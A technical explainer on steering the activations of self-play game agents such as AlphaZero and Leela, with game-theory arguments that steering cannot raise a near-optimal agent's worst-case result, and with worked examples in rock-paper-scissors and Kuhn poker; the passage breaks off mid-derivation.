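# Steering the activations of self-play agents in two-player zero-sum games

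## Background: zero-sum games, self-play networks and activation interventions

A self-play agent is a program that learns a game by playing against itself or copies of itself. The best-known example is DeepMind's AlphaZero. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero became stronger than the other leading programs in chess, shogi and Go through self-play alone, with one architecture for all three games.

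The core of a self-play agent is a neural network, a stack of layers that each turn one list of numbers into another. These numbers are the network's activations. An activation intervention changes them while the network runs, without changing the weights, which are the parameters learned in training. Most research on this technique is on language models, where adding the right list of numbers at one layer can turn a hostile sentence into an affectionate one. The same operation works on networks that play games.

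Pushing a champion chess network to attack more, or a champion poker network to bluff more, can make it better or worse depending on the opponent. Extra aggression may win quickly against a player who defends badly but lose to one who defends well. Some poker researchers make this trade-off deliberately. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) used ordinary training, with no activation intervention, to produce an agent that departs from theoretically safe play to take more from weak opponents. They report no loss against opponents who play safely.

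### Strategies and the game value

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. Two-player poker is an example. Chess is also zero-sum if a win counts as +½, a draw as 0 and a loss as −½, which is the usual scoring minus half a point.

A strategy (called a "policy" in machine learning) is a rule giving the probability of each action in every situation a player can face. A pure strategy puts all the probability on one action in each situation, while a mixed strategy spreads it over several. Strictly, a mixed strategy is a random choice among whole pure strategies, made before play begins, but the two descriptions are equivalent for players who remember everything they have seen.

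Write u(x, y) for the first player's average result when the first player uses strategy x and the second uses y. A cautious first player looks for the x whose worst result is as high as possible. A cautious second player looks for the y that holds the first player's best result as low as possible. With pure strategies these two calculations can disagree badly. In rock-paper-scissors, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a first player who must commit to one throw and reveal it gets −1, while a second player who must do the same concedes +1. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that mixed strategies close the gap:

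max over x of (min over y of u(x, y)) = min over y of (max over x of u(x, y)) = v*

This is the minimax theorem. The game value v* is the average result each side can guarantee with best play. It is 0 in rock-paper-scissors and a draw in tic-tac-toe. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that minimax solutions also exist for sequential games of finite length, such as chess and Go.

An equilibrium strategy is one that guarantees at least v* against every opponent. The name comes from the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that the two ideas coincide in two-player zero-sum games, with or without hidden information. "Equilibrium" and "optimal" therefore mean the same thing in these games, but not in games with more players or shared interests.

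### Best responses and exploitability

Now hold one player's strategy π still. The strategy that scores highest against it is the best response, b(π), and what π earns against b(π) is its worst-case result. Exploitability measures the shortfall:

exploitability of π = v* − u(π, b(π))

Exploitability is zero for an equilibrium strategy and positive for every other. A near-optimal strategy has exploitability of at most some small number ε. Some papers average exploitability over both seats, including *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) and *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026). For a steered agent, the one-sided figure is the natural choice because the intervention changes only one side's play.

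Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example. Suppose a player throws rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. The player's average result is p − s against someone who always throws rock, s − r against constant paper and r − p against constant scissors. These sum to zero, so the smallest cannot be positive, and it is zero only at the equilibrium strategy, r = p = s = ⅓.

Next, a nudge toward rock changes the player's strategy to ½ rock, ¼ paper and ¼ scissors. Constant paper now wins ¼ of a point per game, so exploitability rises from 0 to ¼. Against constant scissors, the nudged strategy earns ¼ of a point per game, while the equilibrium strategy earned nothing. Against constant rock, the nudge makes no difference. An opponent who always throws scissors is fallible, meaning that some strategy earns more than v* against them, but equilibrium play does not necessarily earn that surplus.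 No nudge can improve the equilibrium player's worst case, since v* is by definition the highest payoff any strategy can guarantee.

An exact best response is hard to compute in larger games because it requires a pass through the whole game tree. Timbers and colleagues call this barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, with roughly 10¹⁴ decision points, and intractable for Go, with about 10¹⁷⁰. They instead freeze the agent and train a second agent to beat it. The second agent's winnings are a lower bound on what a true best response would win, so a successful attack shows that the agent can be exploited, but a failed one is little evidence that it can't.

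Exploitability is also a coarse measure in chess and Go. If an agent always plays the same move in the same position, a single losing line lets an opponent beat it every time. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess agent with one such weakness has the same exploitability as an agent that always resigns. They suggest also considering how much training an attacker needs to find the weakness.

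### Hidden information and the need for randomness

Chess and Go are perfect-information games, in which both players see everything that has happened. Optimal play in them needs no randomness. The value of every position can be found by working backwards from the finished positions, whose results the rules fix, and picking the best move for whoever is to play at each step. Each position then has at least one move that keeps its value, even if the opponent knows in advance which move is coming. Often several moves do, and an agent can choose among them without worsening its worst-case result, so even perfect play leaves some room for style.

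Poker is different because an action can reveal information about a player's cards. If a player bets only with strong hands, a watchful opponent will fold to every bet, but if the player also bets with every weak hand, the opponent will call. The player therefore has to bluff at random, at a frequency that leaves the opponent no profit from either calling or folding. Rudolph and colleagues note that some learning algorithms can only represent deterministic strategies and so cannot reach low exploitability in many such games. (Always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors is the extreme case, with exploitability 1.) Steering that shifts probability between two equally good chess moves might be harmless, but a similar shift in poker will often give a well-prepared opponent something to exploit.

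### How a self-play agent is built

The network in an AlphaZero-style agent typically takes a position as input and has two outputs. The policy output gives a probability to each legal move, and the value output predicts the result of the game. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes one such network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project modelled on AlphaZero. The network has 15 layers, each with 768 activations for each of the 64 squares. Both outputs are computed from these shared layers.

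Training alternates between playing and learning. A frozen copy of the network plays against a duplicate of itself, with the help of a search that looks ahead through possible continuations. In the version that Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, sets out, the search repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

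Q is the average evaluation of the positions searched so far after the move, P is the probability the policy output gives the move, and c is a constant. The search favors moves with high P early on, but this bonus shrinks as a move's visits accumulate, so the choice depends increasingly on Q. The agent plays the most-visited move. After the games, training adjusts the policy output toward each move's share of visits and the value output toward the game results. The improved network then guides the next round of search.

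An agent can play with or without search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero searched about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with 70 million for the conventional engine Stockfish. Without search, the agent plays directly from the policy output, and Leela's network is still a strong player. This matters for steering because search can overrule a distorted policy output that the agent would otherwise act on.

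Self-play needs more care in games with hidden information because it can go in cycles. If each new version of an agent learns only to beat the previous one, it can move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Fictitious play and counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) were designed to break such cycles. Fictitious play trains against the average of all past versions, while CFR tracks how much better each alternative action would have done and shifts probability toward the better ones. Rudolph and colleagues compared deep-learning descendants of these methods with generic policy-gradient training, which raises the probability of actions that led to good results. Across 7,000 runs in five games where they could compute exploitability exactly, the specialised methods did not outperform the generic ones. Self-play can also be combined with search. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information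 Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits this combination for Ataraxos, an agent that plays the hidden-piece board game Stratego far above human level.

None of this training provides a proof that the agent is near-optimal in a game as large as chess or Go. An agent may beat every known opponent and still have a weakness that nobody has looked for.

### Steering vectors and concept vectors

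The standard activation intervention is an addition. At a chosen layer, the activations h become

h + α·v

where v, the steering vector, is a fixed direction and α is the strength. A negative α pushes the opposite way. A related operation removes whatever part of h already lies along v. Both rest on the hypothesis, which *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) summarises, that networks represent features as approximately separate directions in the space of activations.

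The simplest way to compute v is to average the activations on examples that show some behaviour, average those on examples that do not, and subtract the second average from the first. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) does this in a language model, rescales the result to length one and adds it at layer 40, so that the change can affect the remaining half of the network.

Steering with a difference of average activations can fail in game-playing agents. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) trained a small network to reach a goal by either of two routes, then tried to steer it toward the upper one. The network took the upper route with probability 0.43 without steering and 0.41 with the difference of averages. At the fork, it receives the same input whichever route it is about to take, so the activations there are identical and their difference is zero. Any difference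 comes from later squares and reflects the consequences of the choice. Their own method, which is still an activation intervention because it leaves the weights unchanged, computes the changes in activations that would make the rewarded actions more probable and averages them into one vector. Steering with this vector raised the probability of taking the upper route to 0.82.

A second source of directions is a probe, a simple model that predicts from the activations whether some concept is present. In a chess network the concept might be "White has more space" or "the side to move has a bishop", and the direction that the probe finds is a concept vector. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for such vectors in AlphaZero by sorting positions into those with the concept and those without it. They then solved for the sparsest vector v whose inner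 product with the activations (the concept score, v·h) is at least as high on every position of the first kind as on every position of the second. For the presence of particular pieces, the ordering held for 99% of unseen cases at one late layer; for the hand-written evaluation terms of Stockfish, 76%. To amplify a concept they replaced h by

(1 − α)·h + α·β·(‖h‖/‖v‖)·v

which shrinks the original activations slightly and adds the concept vector at a size proportional to theirs. The amplification step matters as a test. A concept can be readable from a network's activations without having any influence on its moves, and only an intervention can tell the difference.

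A gradient can also supply a steering direction without a probe. Sandmann and colleagues took a hand-written chess score, such as king safety, and calculated its average change after a move drawn from Leela's policy. The gradient of this average change shows how to shift the activations so that the policy favours safer or riskier moves. They averaged the gradient over many ordinary positions to get one vector per concept and layer, and used these vectors to steer Leela away from safe moves.

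The remaining common source needs no labels at all. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that re-expresses activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. It computes f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and rebuilds the activations as ĥ = W₂f + b₂. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·(sum of the entries of f)

so the first term rewards accurate rebuilding and the second keeps most entries of f at zero. Each column of W₂ is then a candidate direction for steering. Poupart applied a variant to Leela and found features that seemed to respond to rook threats and to the protection of pieces. Those examples were hand-picked, and a label on such a feature is a guess until someone intervenes on it.

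Whatever its source, the vector changes the move probabilities in potentially every position, so in game-theoretic terms a steered agent is a player with a different strategy. A vector added before the network splits into its policy and value branches can alter the agent's evaluations as well as its move preferences, and a search would then rely on the altered evaluations. If the vector is added inside the policy branch, the evaluations don't change.

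### Elo ratings and what they leave out

Chess players and programs usually measure strength by Elo rating, a number fitted to match results. If A has rating R_A and B has R_B, A's expected score per game, counting a draw as half, is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 75 points thus predicts a score of about 0.61, and a lead of 200 about 0.76. The prediction depends only on the difference between two ratings, and that difference is relative to a pool of players. The website Lichess keeps separate ratings for bullet, blitz and rapid games, which have different time controls. Playing there without search, the same Leela network earned 2306 in bullet, 2099 in blitz and 2237 in rapid.

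The Elo formula assumes that strength is additive on a single scale. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, show that it can misrank players even when no cycles exist. Suppose player A beats B 55% of the time and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 99% of the time. Elo ranks B highest, even though A is favored against both B and C.

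When strategies beat one another in a cycle, a player's rating can be unrelated to its worst-case result. In a round-robin among four players, suppose one always plays rock, one paper and one scissors, while the fourth plays the equilibrium strategy. All four average half a point per game and get the same rating, though the first three have exploitability 1 and the fourth has 0. If two more scissors players join, the rock player has the highest average, 0.7, but its exploitability is still 1.

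Match results can also understate how exploitable an agent is. Timbers and colleagues had a poorly trained agent play a near-equilibrium one in Leduc poker, a small version of poker used in research. The near-equilibrium agent won 0.72 units per game, about 30% of what a best response would have won. The poorly trained agent was slightly more exploitable than a player acting at random.

Ratings are still useful evidence. Rudolph and colleagues remark that in complex games low exploitability, even if nonzero, tends to go with reliable wins in practice, and most opponents play far from a best response. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its agent held the top of a strategy game's public ladder over two months, which is good evidence of its strength against the people and programs on that ladder. Similarly, a steered agent that gains 50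 Elo points has done better against a particular pool of opponents, but its worst-case result may have fallen.

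## Why steering a near-optimal agent cannot improve its worst-case result

Steering replaces the agent's original strategy, π₀, with another strategy, π_α, where α is the strength at which the steering vector is added. The argument below requires only that π_α is a strategy for the game, which is always true. It therefore does not depend on the layer, the source of the vector or whether the agent searches.

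### A limit on the gain, and almost none on the loss

Let W(π) = u(π, b(π)) be the worst-case result of π, so that its exploitability is v* − W(π). Suppose π₀ has exploitability of at most ε. Then, for every vector and every strength,

W(π_α) − W(π₀) ≤ ε

The game value v* is the highest worst-case result any strategy can achieve, so W(π_α) ≤ v*. Since π₀ is within ε of optimal, W(π₀) ≥ v* − ε. Subtracting gives W(π_α) − W(π₀) ≤ ε. The same bound applies to retraining, a new search or a different network, because the proof doesn't depend on how the agent's strategy was changed.

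The only general limit on how far steering can lower an agent's worst-case payoff is the lowest payoff in the game. Steering can raise the worst-case payoff of a rock-paper-scissors player with exploitability 0.01 by at most 0.01 per game, but it would lower that payoff by 0.99 if it made the player always choose rock. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) calls a strategy "ε-safe" if its worst-case payoff is at least v* − ε. A near-optimal agent is ε-safe for a small ε before steering, but steering does not guarantee that it stays so.

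The bound compares strategies by their results against their own best responses, so a steered agent can do better against an old attacker and still be less secure than before. Suppose a player leans slightly toward rock in rock-paper-scissors, and an adversary has learned to always play paper. If the player is steered to always play scissors, it beats that adversary every time, and its average result improves by more than a point per game. But its worst-case result drops to −1, because an opponent can switch to rock. A fair test therefore has to train a new attacker against the steered agent. Even that test cannot establish ε, because a trained attacker, like those of Timbers and colleagues, gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

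### Why small departures cost in proportion to their size

At a mixed equilibrium, an agent's worst-case result usually has a corner at its maximum, so mild steering of an optimal agent can lower it roughly in proportion to the step size t. If the maximum were smooth, the slope there would be zero and the loss would be roughly proportional to t², which is much smaller when t is small.

To see why, let x list the probabilities that the agent gives to its pure strategies. Against any one opponent strategy y, the average result u(x, y) is linear in x. The worst-case result W(x) is the minimum of u(x, y) over all y, and it is enough to check the opponent's pure strategies, because a mixed strategy's result is an average of theirs. So in a finite game W is the minimum of finitely many linear functions. A function like that is concave, meaning that for any two strategies x₀ and x₁ and any t between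 0 and 1,

W((1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁) ≥ (1 − t)·W(x₀) + t·W(x₁)

This holds because the blended strategy earns exactly (1 − t)·u(x₀, y) + t·u(x₁, y) against each y, and u(x₀, y) and u(x₁, y) are at least the worst-case payoffs of x₀ and x₁, respectively.

In rock-paper-scissors, W is the smallest of p − s, s − r and r − p. Its graph consists of three planes that meet at r = p = s = ⅓, and W falls linearly in every direction from there.

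The same reasoning works at an equilibrium of any finite game. The opponent typically has several pure replies that hold the agent to exactly v*. A small shift in the agent's strategy changes its result against each of these replies at a constant rate. If any of these rates is negative, the opponent chooses the reply with the most negative one, and the agent's worst-case result falls in proportion to the size of the shift. If none is negative, the worst case stays at v* for small shifts, and the agent is still playing an equilibrium strategy. Because the worst-case result is concave in the agent's strategy, doubling a shift in the same direction at least doubles the loss.

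How steep the slope is depends on the game. Anagnostides and Sandholm (2024), in *Convergence of log(1/ε) for Gradient-Based Algorithms in Zero-Sum Games*, work with the inequality

exploitability of both players, added ≥ κ · distance to the nearest equilibrium

where κ is a positive constant of the game. With the opponent at equilibrium, the left side is just the steered agent's exploitability. They also show that κ can be as close to zero as one likes, even with three actions per player. In their example, the players' choices matter only if they match, and the first player then pays γ, 2γ or 1, depending on the action. With γ = 0.01, the first player's equilibrium strategy plays the three actions about 66%, 33% and 1% of the time. Moving all the probability to the first action is a large change of style, but it costs only 0.003 per game. Moving it all to the third costs 0.99. Very shallow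 slopes seem to be rare accidents, though: Anagnostides and Sandholm prove that a little random noise in the payoffs makes a tiny κ unlikely. *The Power of Regularization in Solving Extensive-Form Games* (2022) has a similar result for games with a tree of decisions, such as poker, at least for strategies that keep a minimum weight on everything the equilibria use.

This argument concerns straight lines in strategy space. Increasing α moves a steered network along a curve instead, so its loss need not grow steadily with α. An agent can follow a straight line by deciding at random before each game whether to steer. If an equilibrium agent steers in one game out of ten, its worst-case loss is at most a tenth of what it would be if it always steered, and its gain against any fixed opponent is exactly a tenth.

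Researchers often limit interventions by capping the KL divergence between the old and new action probabilities, which is the sum over actions of π₀(a)·ln(π₀(a)/π_α(a)). For small shifts in these probabilities, the KL divergence grows with the square of the shift, while the worst-case loss grows in proportion to the shift. A KL divergence of 0.1 is enough to move a rock-paper-scissors player from equal thirds to 5/9 rock, 2/9 paper and 2/9 scissors, which loses a third of a point per game in the worst case. Cutting the cap a hundredfold, to 0.001, reduces that loss only about tenfold.

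### What steering earns against one particular opponent

Against an opponent who does not respond perfectly, the relevant quantity is the gain G = u(π_α, y) − u(π₀, y), where y is the opponent's fixed strategy. It has an exact formula:

G = Σ over I of P_α(I) · Σ over a of [π_α(a|I) − π₀(a|I)] · Q(I, a)

I runs over the agent's decision points. In poker, all the deals that look the same to the agent count as one decision point. P_α(I) is the probability that the steered agent reaches I against this opponent. Q(I, a) is the average final result if the agent plays a at I and then continues without steering.

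Liu, Li and Togelius (2020) prove an equivalent formula in terms of counterfactual values in *Model-Free Neural Counterfactual Regret Minimization with Bootstrap Learning*. As *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (2024) explains, a counterfactual value is a Q-value multiplied by the probability that the opponent and chance bring the game to a given point. Multiplying the counterfactual value by the agent's own probability of reaching that point converts one formula into the other.

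The formula combines steered reach probabilities with unsteered action values because it adds up the effects of switching the agent to steering one decision at a time. Suppose the agent uses steering for its first k decisions in a game and plays normally afterwards. Raising k by one changes only one decision. The agent reaches that decision through steered play and continues from it through unsteered play, so the change in its average result is that decision's term in the formula. Adding these changes from k = 0 to the end of the game gives G.

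Steering therefore raises the agent's score against this opponent if, on balance, it moves probability toward actions that the opponent handles badly, at decision points that the steered agent reaches. Suppose a vector for aggressive chess moves 0.2 of probability from a quiet move to a sacrifice, in a position that arises in one game out of ten, and the opponent defends so poorly that the sacrifice is worth 0.3 points more. That adds 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006 points per game. If the same vector also shifts 0.05 of probability onto a pawn move that weakens the agent's position in half of all games, and that move is worth 0.3 points less, it subtracts 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.0075 points per game, for a net loss of 0.0015.

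Against an opponent y, no strategy can earn more than v* plus y's exploitability, and a near-optimal agent already earns at least v* − ε. Steering can therefore raise the agent's payoff against y by at most y's exploitability plus ε, which is almost nothing if y is also near-optimal.

Steering may add little even against a weak opponent, because ordinary sound play already takes advantage of some mistakes. In experiments by Timbers and colleagues, a near-equilibrium agent took 30% of the available winnings from a poorly trained opponent in Leduc poker and 87% in Liar's Dice. A change of strategy perfectly suited to the opponent could have added a lot in Leduc poker but not much in Liar's Dice.

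### The trade-off in rock-paper-scissors

Steering toward rock moves a player from the equilibrium to throwing rock with probability ⅓ + 2d and paper and scissors with probability ⅓ − d each. The opponent throws scissors too often, with probability ⅓ + 2e, and rock and paper with probability ⅓ − e each.

Against this opponent, rock earns 3e on average, paper −3e and scissors 0. There is only one decision point, so the gain formula gives

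G = 2d · 3e + (−d) · (−3e) + (−d) · 0 = 9de

The opponent's best response is to always play paper, which gives the steered player an expected payoff of (⅓ − d) − (⅓ + 2d) = −3d. The steered player's worst-case expected loss is therefore 3d.

With d = 0.05 and e = 0.1, the player throws rock about 43% of the time and the opponent throws scissors about 53% of the time. Steering then gains 0.045 per game against this opponent and loses 0.15 against the best responder. Let q be the chance that the opponent is the scissors player, with the best responder as the only alternative. Steering pays on average if

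q · 9de > (1 − q) · 3d, that is, if q > 1 / (1 + 3e)

For e = 0.1 the threshold is about 77%. The strength d cancels out, so gentler steering lowers the stakes without improving the odds.

| Opponent's scissors rate | e | Gain at d = 0.05 | Break-even chance of facing this opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.01 | 0.0045 | 97% |
| 43% | 0.05 | 0.0225 | 87% |
| 53% | 0.10 | 0.045 | 77% |
| 73% | 0.20 | 0.09 | 62.5% |
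| 100% | ⅓ | 0.15 | 50% |

A best responder is a harsh choice for the other possible opponent. If that opponent plays the equilibrium strategy instead, steering loses nothing against them, so any chance of meeting the scissors player makes it worthwhile. Ganzfried builds a similar mixture into a solution concept, in which the opponent tries to minimise the agent's result with some chosen probability and otherwise plays rationally. The result of steering also depends on the sign of e. The same vector loses 9d|e| per game against someone who throws scissors too rarely, and gains nothing on average against a population whose biases average zero.

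Steering toward rock by taking probability equally from paper and scissors is also not the best choice here, because only paper does badly against this opponent. Moving 0.15 of probability from paper to rock has the same worst-case loss, 0.15, but gains 0.09 instead of 0.045, so the break-even chance drops from 77% to 62.5%. Poker researchers directly compute departures like this, suited to a particular opponent, and call them restricted Nash responses. There is no reason to expect a steering vector found by looking for the concept "rock" to produce one.

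### Where steering is free, and where it can help the worst case

Equal-value choices are actions or strategies that all keep the game value, such as several chess moves that all hold a draw. W stays at its maximum across these choices. The agent can pick the one that its opponent is most likely to answer badly, and so gain against a fallible opponent without worsening its result against a perfect one.

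Anagnostides and Sandholm note that a zero-sum game with randomly drawn payoffs has a unique equilibrium with probability 1. But the payoffs in real games are far from random. Chess has only three results, so moves often tie in value, and even in Kuhn poker, a toy game with three cards, the first player has a family of equilibrium strategies.

In games that need randomness, actions that earn the same against an equilibrium opponent may not be equal-value choices for the agent. In rock-paper-scissors, all three actions earn the same against such an opponent, but if the agent plays one more often, the opponent can change its reply. The agent's equilibrium strategy therefore has to stay mixed. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this with ordinary single-agent training, where randomness mostly serves exploration and fades as the agent improves.

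Some shifts are also too small to change how the agent plays. An agent that always plays its most probable move keeps the same strategy until the vector changes which move ranks first. If a network gives its top two moves probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, steering has to double the weight of the second move relative to the first before the agent switches moves, which can change the result. Search makes the choice of move even less sensitive to steering when the vector affects only move probabilities. If an agent samples its moves instead, any change in their probabilities changes its strategy.

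The remaining exception is an agent that was never near-optimal, since the bound leaves plenty of room for improvement when ε is large. Many trained agents are in this position, even in small games where exploitability can be measured. Rudolph and colleagues stopped their training runs at 10 million steps, and their preliminary experiments suggested that exploitability was still falling for every algorithm. In three of the same games, the algorithm in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* later reached exploitability more than 15% below that of carefully tuned competitors. The gain came from better training, without any activation intervention, but it shows that those competitors could be improved.

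For chess and Go programs, ε may be as large as the rules allow, since a single losing line makes a deterministic agent fully exploitable. Go programs far above human level have lost to trained adversaries. A steering vector could repair such a weakness without contradicting the theorem, but it would have to change the agent's moves in the losing line without creating another. There is no general reason to expect this of a vector found by looking for a concept such as king safety.

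### Opponents who learn

A vector with a fixed direction and strength gives the agent a fixed strategy, even if that strategy is randomized. Timbers and colleagues explain that once one player's strategy is fixed, the game becomes a single-player learning problem for the other. The opponent can learn what works through trial and error, without knowing about the vector or looking inside the network.

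In the rock-paper-scissors example, the steered player throws rock 10 percentage points more often than chance. After about 90 games, that excess is around two standard errors, enough to make an attentive opponent suspicious. By then the player has won about 4 points because the opponent throws scissors too often. If the opponent switches to constant paper, the player loses 0.15 points per game and has lost those winnings after 27 more games.

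The player can remove the vector at any time, which helps if it quickly notices that the opponent has changed their behaviour. Switching the vector on and off at random doesn't solve the problem, because a random schedule is also a mixed strategy and has its own best response.

An equilibrium agent's strategy is also fixed, but an opponent who studies it for as long as they like cannot gain anything beyond v*. A fixed strategy is dangerous when its exploitability is positive, and steering a near-optimal agent usually raises exploitability.

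### One vector for every position

Under the gain formula, the ideal change against a known opponent varies between decision points. The agent should bluff more at some, less at others, and play the same way at most. A standard steering vector adds the same numbers to the activations at every decision point, so it might encourage a sacrifice in the one position where the opponent defends badly and also in many positions where they don't.

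The effect of the added numbers depends on the position because the later layers are non-linear. If a ReLU unit outputs zero, a small push leaves its output at zero, while a large one can raise it. In the final step, which turns scores into probabilities, the same change in scores barely affects the probabilities when one move is nearly certain but affects them a lot when several moves have similar scores. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier work on language models in which a single vector had the intended effect on some inputs but failed or had the opposite effect on others.

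Doubling the strength therefore need not double the effect. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an example from robot control, with vectors derived from the changes that reinforcement learning had made to a network's activations. On one set of tasks, the unsteered network succeeded 82.8% of the time. Success rose to 88.2% at strength 0.5, then fell to 84.4% at strength 1, 79.8% at 1.5 and 73.2% at 2. On another set, success hardly changed at strength 0.5 and was still rising at strength 2, where it reached 98.8%. A strength that suits one kind of situation can be too high for another.

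Reversing a vector does not reliably reverse the behaviour either. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) tested a language model on economic games such as the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how much money to share. The model gave away $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with a vector for altruism. Steering against altruism had weaker and more erratic effects, and the model's answers became less coherent as the steering strength increased. These games are not zero-sum, so the results show how well steering controls behaviour but have no bearing on exploitability.

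### Tests in a gridworld and in simulated football

In the two-route test by Poupart and colleagues, a network moves a piece across a small grid, either above or below the middle. The researchers trained the network only to reach the goal, froze its weights, recorded its runs and used them to fit interventions that favour one route. They chose each intervention's strength on separate validation data and repeated the fitting with five random seeds.

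The experiments covered the difference of averages, the paper's own policy-gradient steering, and two more elaborate methods from earlier research. K-Steer trains a classifier to recognise the desired behaviour from the activations and follows the classifier's gradient. COAST fits filters to the activations from successful and failed attempts, then multiplies the activations by a combination of these filters. Fine-tuning, which changes the weights, served as a comparison.

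| Method | Chance of upper route, steered up | Chance of lower route, steered down | Path length, steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.43 | 0.57 | 4.36 |
| Random vector | 0.45 | 0.57 | 4.36 |
| Difference of averages | 0.41 | 0.52 | 4.33 |
| K-Steer | 0.45 | 0.56 | 4.34 |
| COAST | 0.49 | 0.51 | 4.61 |
| Policy-gradient steering | 0.82 | 0.83 | 4.54 |
| Fine-tuning (weights changed) | 0.86 | 0.92 | 4.59 |

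The standard deviations of the route probabilities across seeds were between 0.02 and 0.13, so the three older steering methods did no better, or only barely better, than a random vector. Using just one example journey per route made little difference. Policy-gradient steering still reached 0.82 and 0.83, while the difference of averages stayed at 0.40 and 0.55. When every method was set to the same KL divergence of 0.1, policy-gradient steering sent the piece along the upper route with probability 0.80 and fine-tuning did so with probability 0.83. The vector has 32 numbers, compared with 484 changed weights for fine-tuning.

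The failures matter for games because if a vector does not change the decision at the fork, every difference π_α(a|I) − π₀(a|I) that counts in the gain formula is close to zero.

The successful vector acted at every square, including where it made the correct move less likely. At the start square, it raised the average probability of moving up from 0.42 to 0.73, as intended. In the top right corner, where the piece has to turn down toward the goal, it also raised the probability of moving up, from 0.05 to 0.19, and lowered that of the correct move from 0.93 to 0.75. The piece still reached the goal, but its paths were about 4% longer on average. This is a gentle test, because the two routes are equally short, so neither choice is worse, and no opponent can punish a wasted move.

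The football experiments in the same study include an opponent. The researchers steered a team of simulated players that relies on pressing and rarely passes. When the team played an unsteered copy of itself, a vector for passing raised its completed passes from 6 to about 30 per match, while a random vector of the same size had no such effect. The steered team showed no sign of playing better, and its average goal difference went from +0.2 to −0.4.

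In another experiment, they used matches against one opponent, a defensive passing team, to fit a vector for improving the goal difference. With steering, the average goal difference rose from −1.0 to +0.2 against that opponent but fell from +0.2 to −0.4 against an unsteered copy of the steered team. We would expect this pattern from a strategy tailored to one opponent's mistakes. But each average comes from only a handful of matches, with standard deviations of between half a goal and one and a quarter goals, so chance could also have produced it.

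## Kuhn poker and other small games where the cost can be computed exactly

In simulated football, a change of half a goal in the average result can be due to chance. In a game with a dozen decision points, a computer can remove this uncertainty by searching the whole game tree, finding the exact best response and calculating how much any change of strategy affects the expected result. Kuhn poker is small enough to do most of this by hand.

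### The rules and the first player's equilibria

Harold Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950) describes a version of poker with only three cards, a jack, a queen and a king. Each player antes one chip and draws a card, and nobody sees the third. The first player checks or bets one chip. After a bet, the second player calls by matching it, or folds. After a check, the second player checks or bets one chip, and if they bet, the first player calls or folds. If nobody folds, the player with the higher card wins one chip from the opponent, or two if there was a bet. A player who folds loses the ante.

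The first player has 27 pure strategies and the second has 64, but most of them include a dominated move, which is one that some alternative always matches or beats. Neither player should fold a king to a bet or call with a jack, and the second player should always bet a king after a check. Betting a queen is pointless, whether as the first move or after a check, because a jack will fold and a king will call.

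That leaves five probabilities. The first player bets the jack (a bluff) with probability j, bets the king with probability k, and calls with the queen with probability q after checking and facing a bet. The second player bluffs with the jack with probability b after a check, and calls with the queen with probability s after a bet. The six deals are equally likely.

| First player's card | Second player's card | First player's average result |
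|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | j(2 − 3s) − 1 |
| Jack | King | −1 − j |
| Queen | Jack | 1 + b(3q − 2) |
| Queen | King | −1 − q |
| King | Jack | 1 + b(1 − k) |
| King | Queen | 1 + ks |

Adding these up and dividing by six gives the first player's average result per hand:

u = [s·(k − 3j) + b·(3q − 1 − k) + j − q] / 6

The second player controls only s and b. The first player can make both brackets zero by setting k = 3j and q = j + ⅓. The second player's choices then have no effect on the payoff, which is (j − q)/6 = −1/18. The second player can cancel all the terms in j, k and q by setting b = s = ⅓, which also gives the first player −1/18. So the game value is −1/18 for the first player, a loss of about 0.056 chips a hand.

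Writing c for the jack bluff, the first player's equilibria are:

- bet the jack with probability c, anywhere from 0 to ⅓
- bet the king with probability 3c
- check the queen, and call a bet with it with probability c + ⅓

At c = 0, the first player never bets, even with the king. At c = ⅓, the first player always bets the king, bluffs with the jack a third of the time and calls with the queen two thirds of the time. These very different styles are equal-value choices because they have the same worst-case result. The second player has only one optimal strategy, b = s = ⅓.

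Kuhn varied the size of the bet and found that the first player has a family of optimal strategies only when the bet equals the ante. If the bet is smaller, the first player has one optimal strategy and always bets the king. If the bet is between one and two antes, the first player again has only one, and never bets the king or bluffs.

### One deviation worked by hand

Suppose we start from any member of the family with c below ⅓ and increase only the probability of bluffing with a jack, by δ. The extra bluffs change the result in two of the six deals.

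Against an opponent who always calls with the queen, a bluff loses two chips where a check would have lost one. It does the same against the king. That is one extra chip lost in each of two deals, so the average result changes by

δ · (−1 − 1) / 6 = −δ/3

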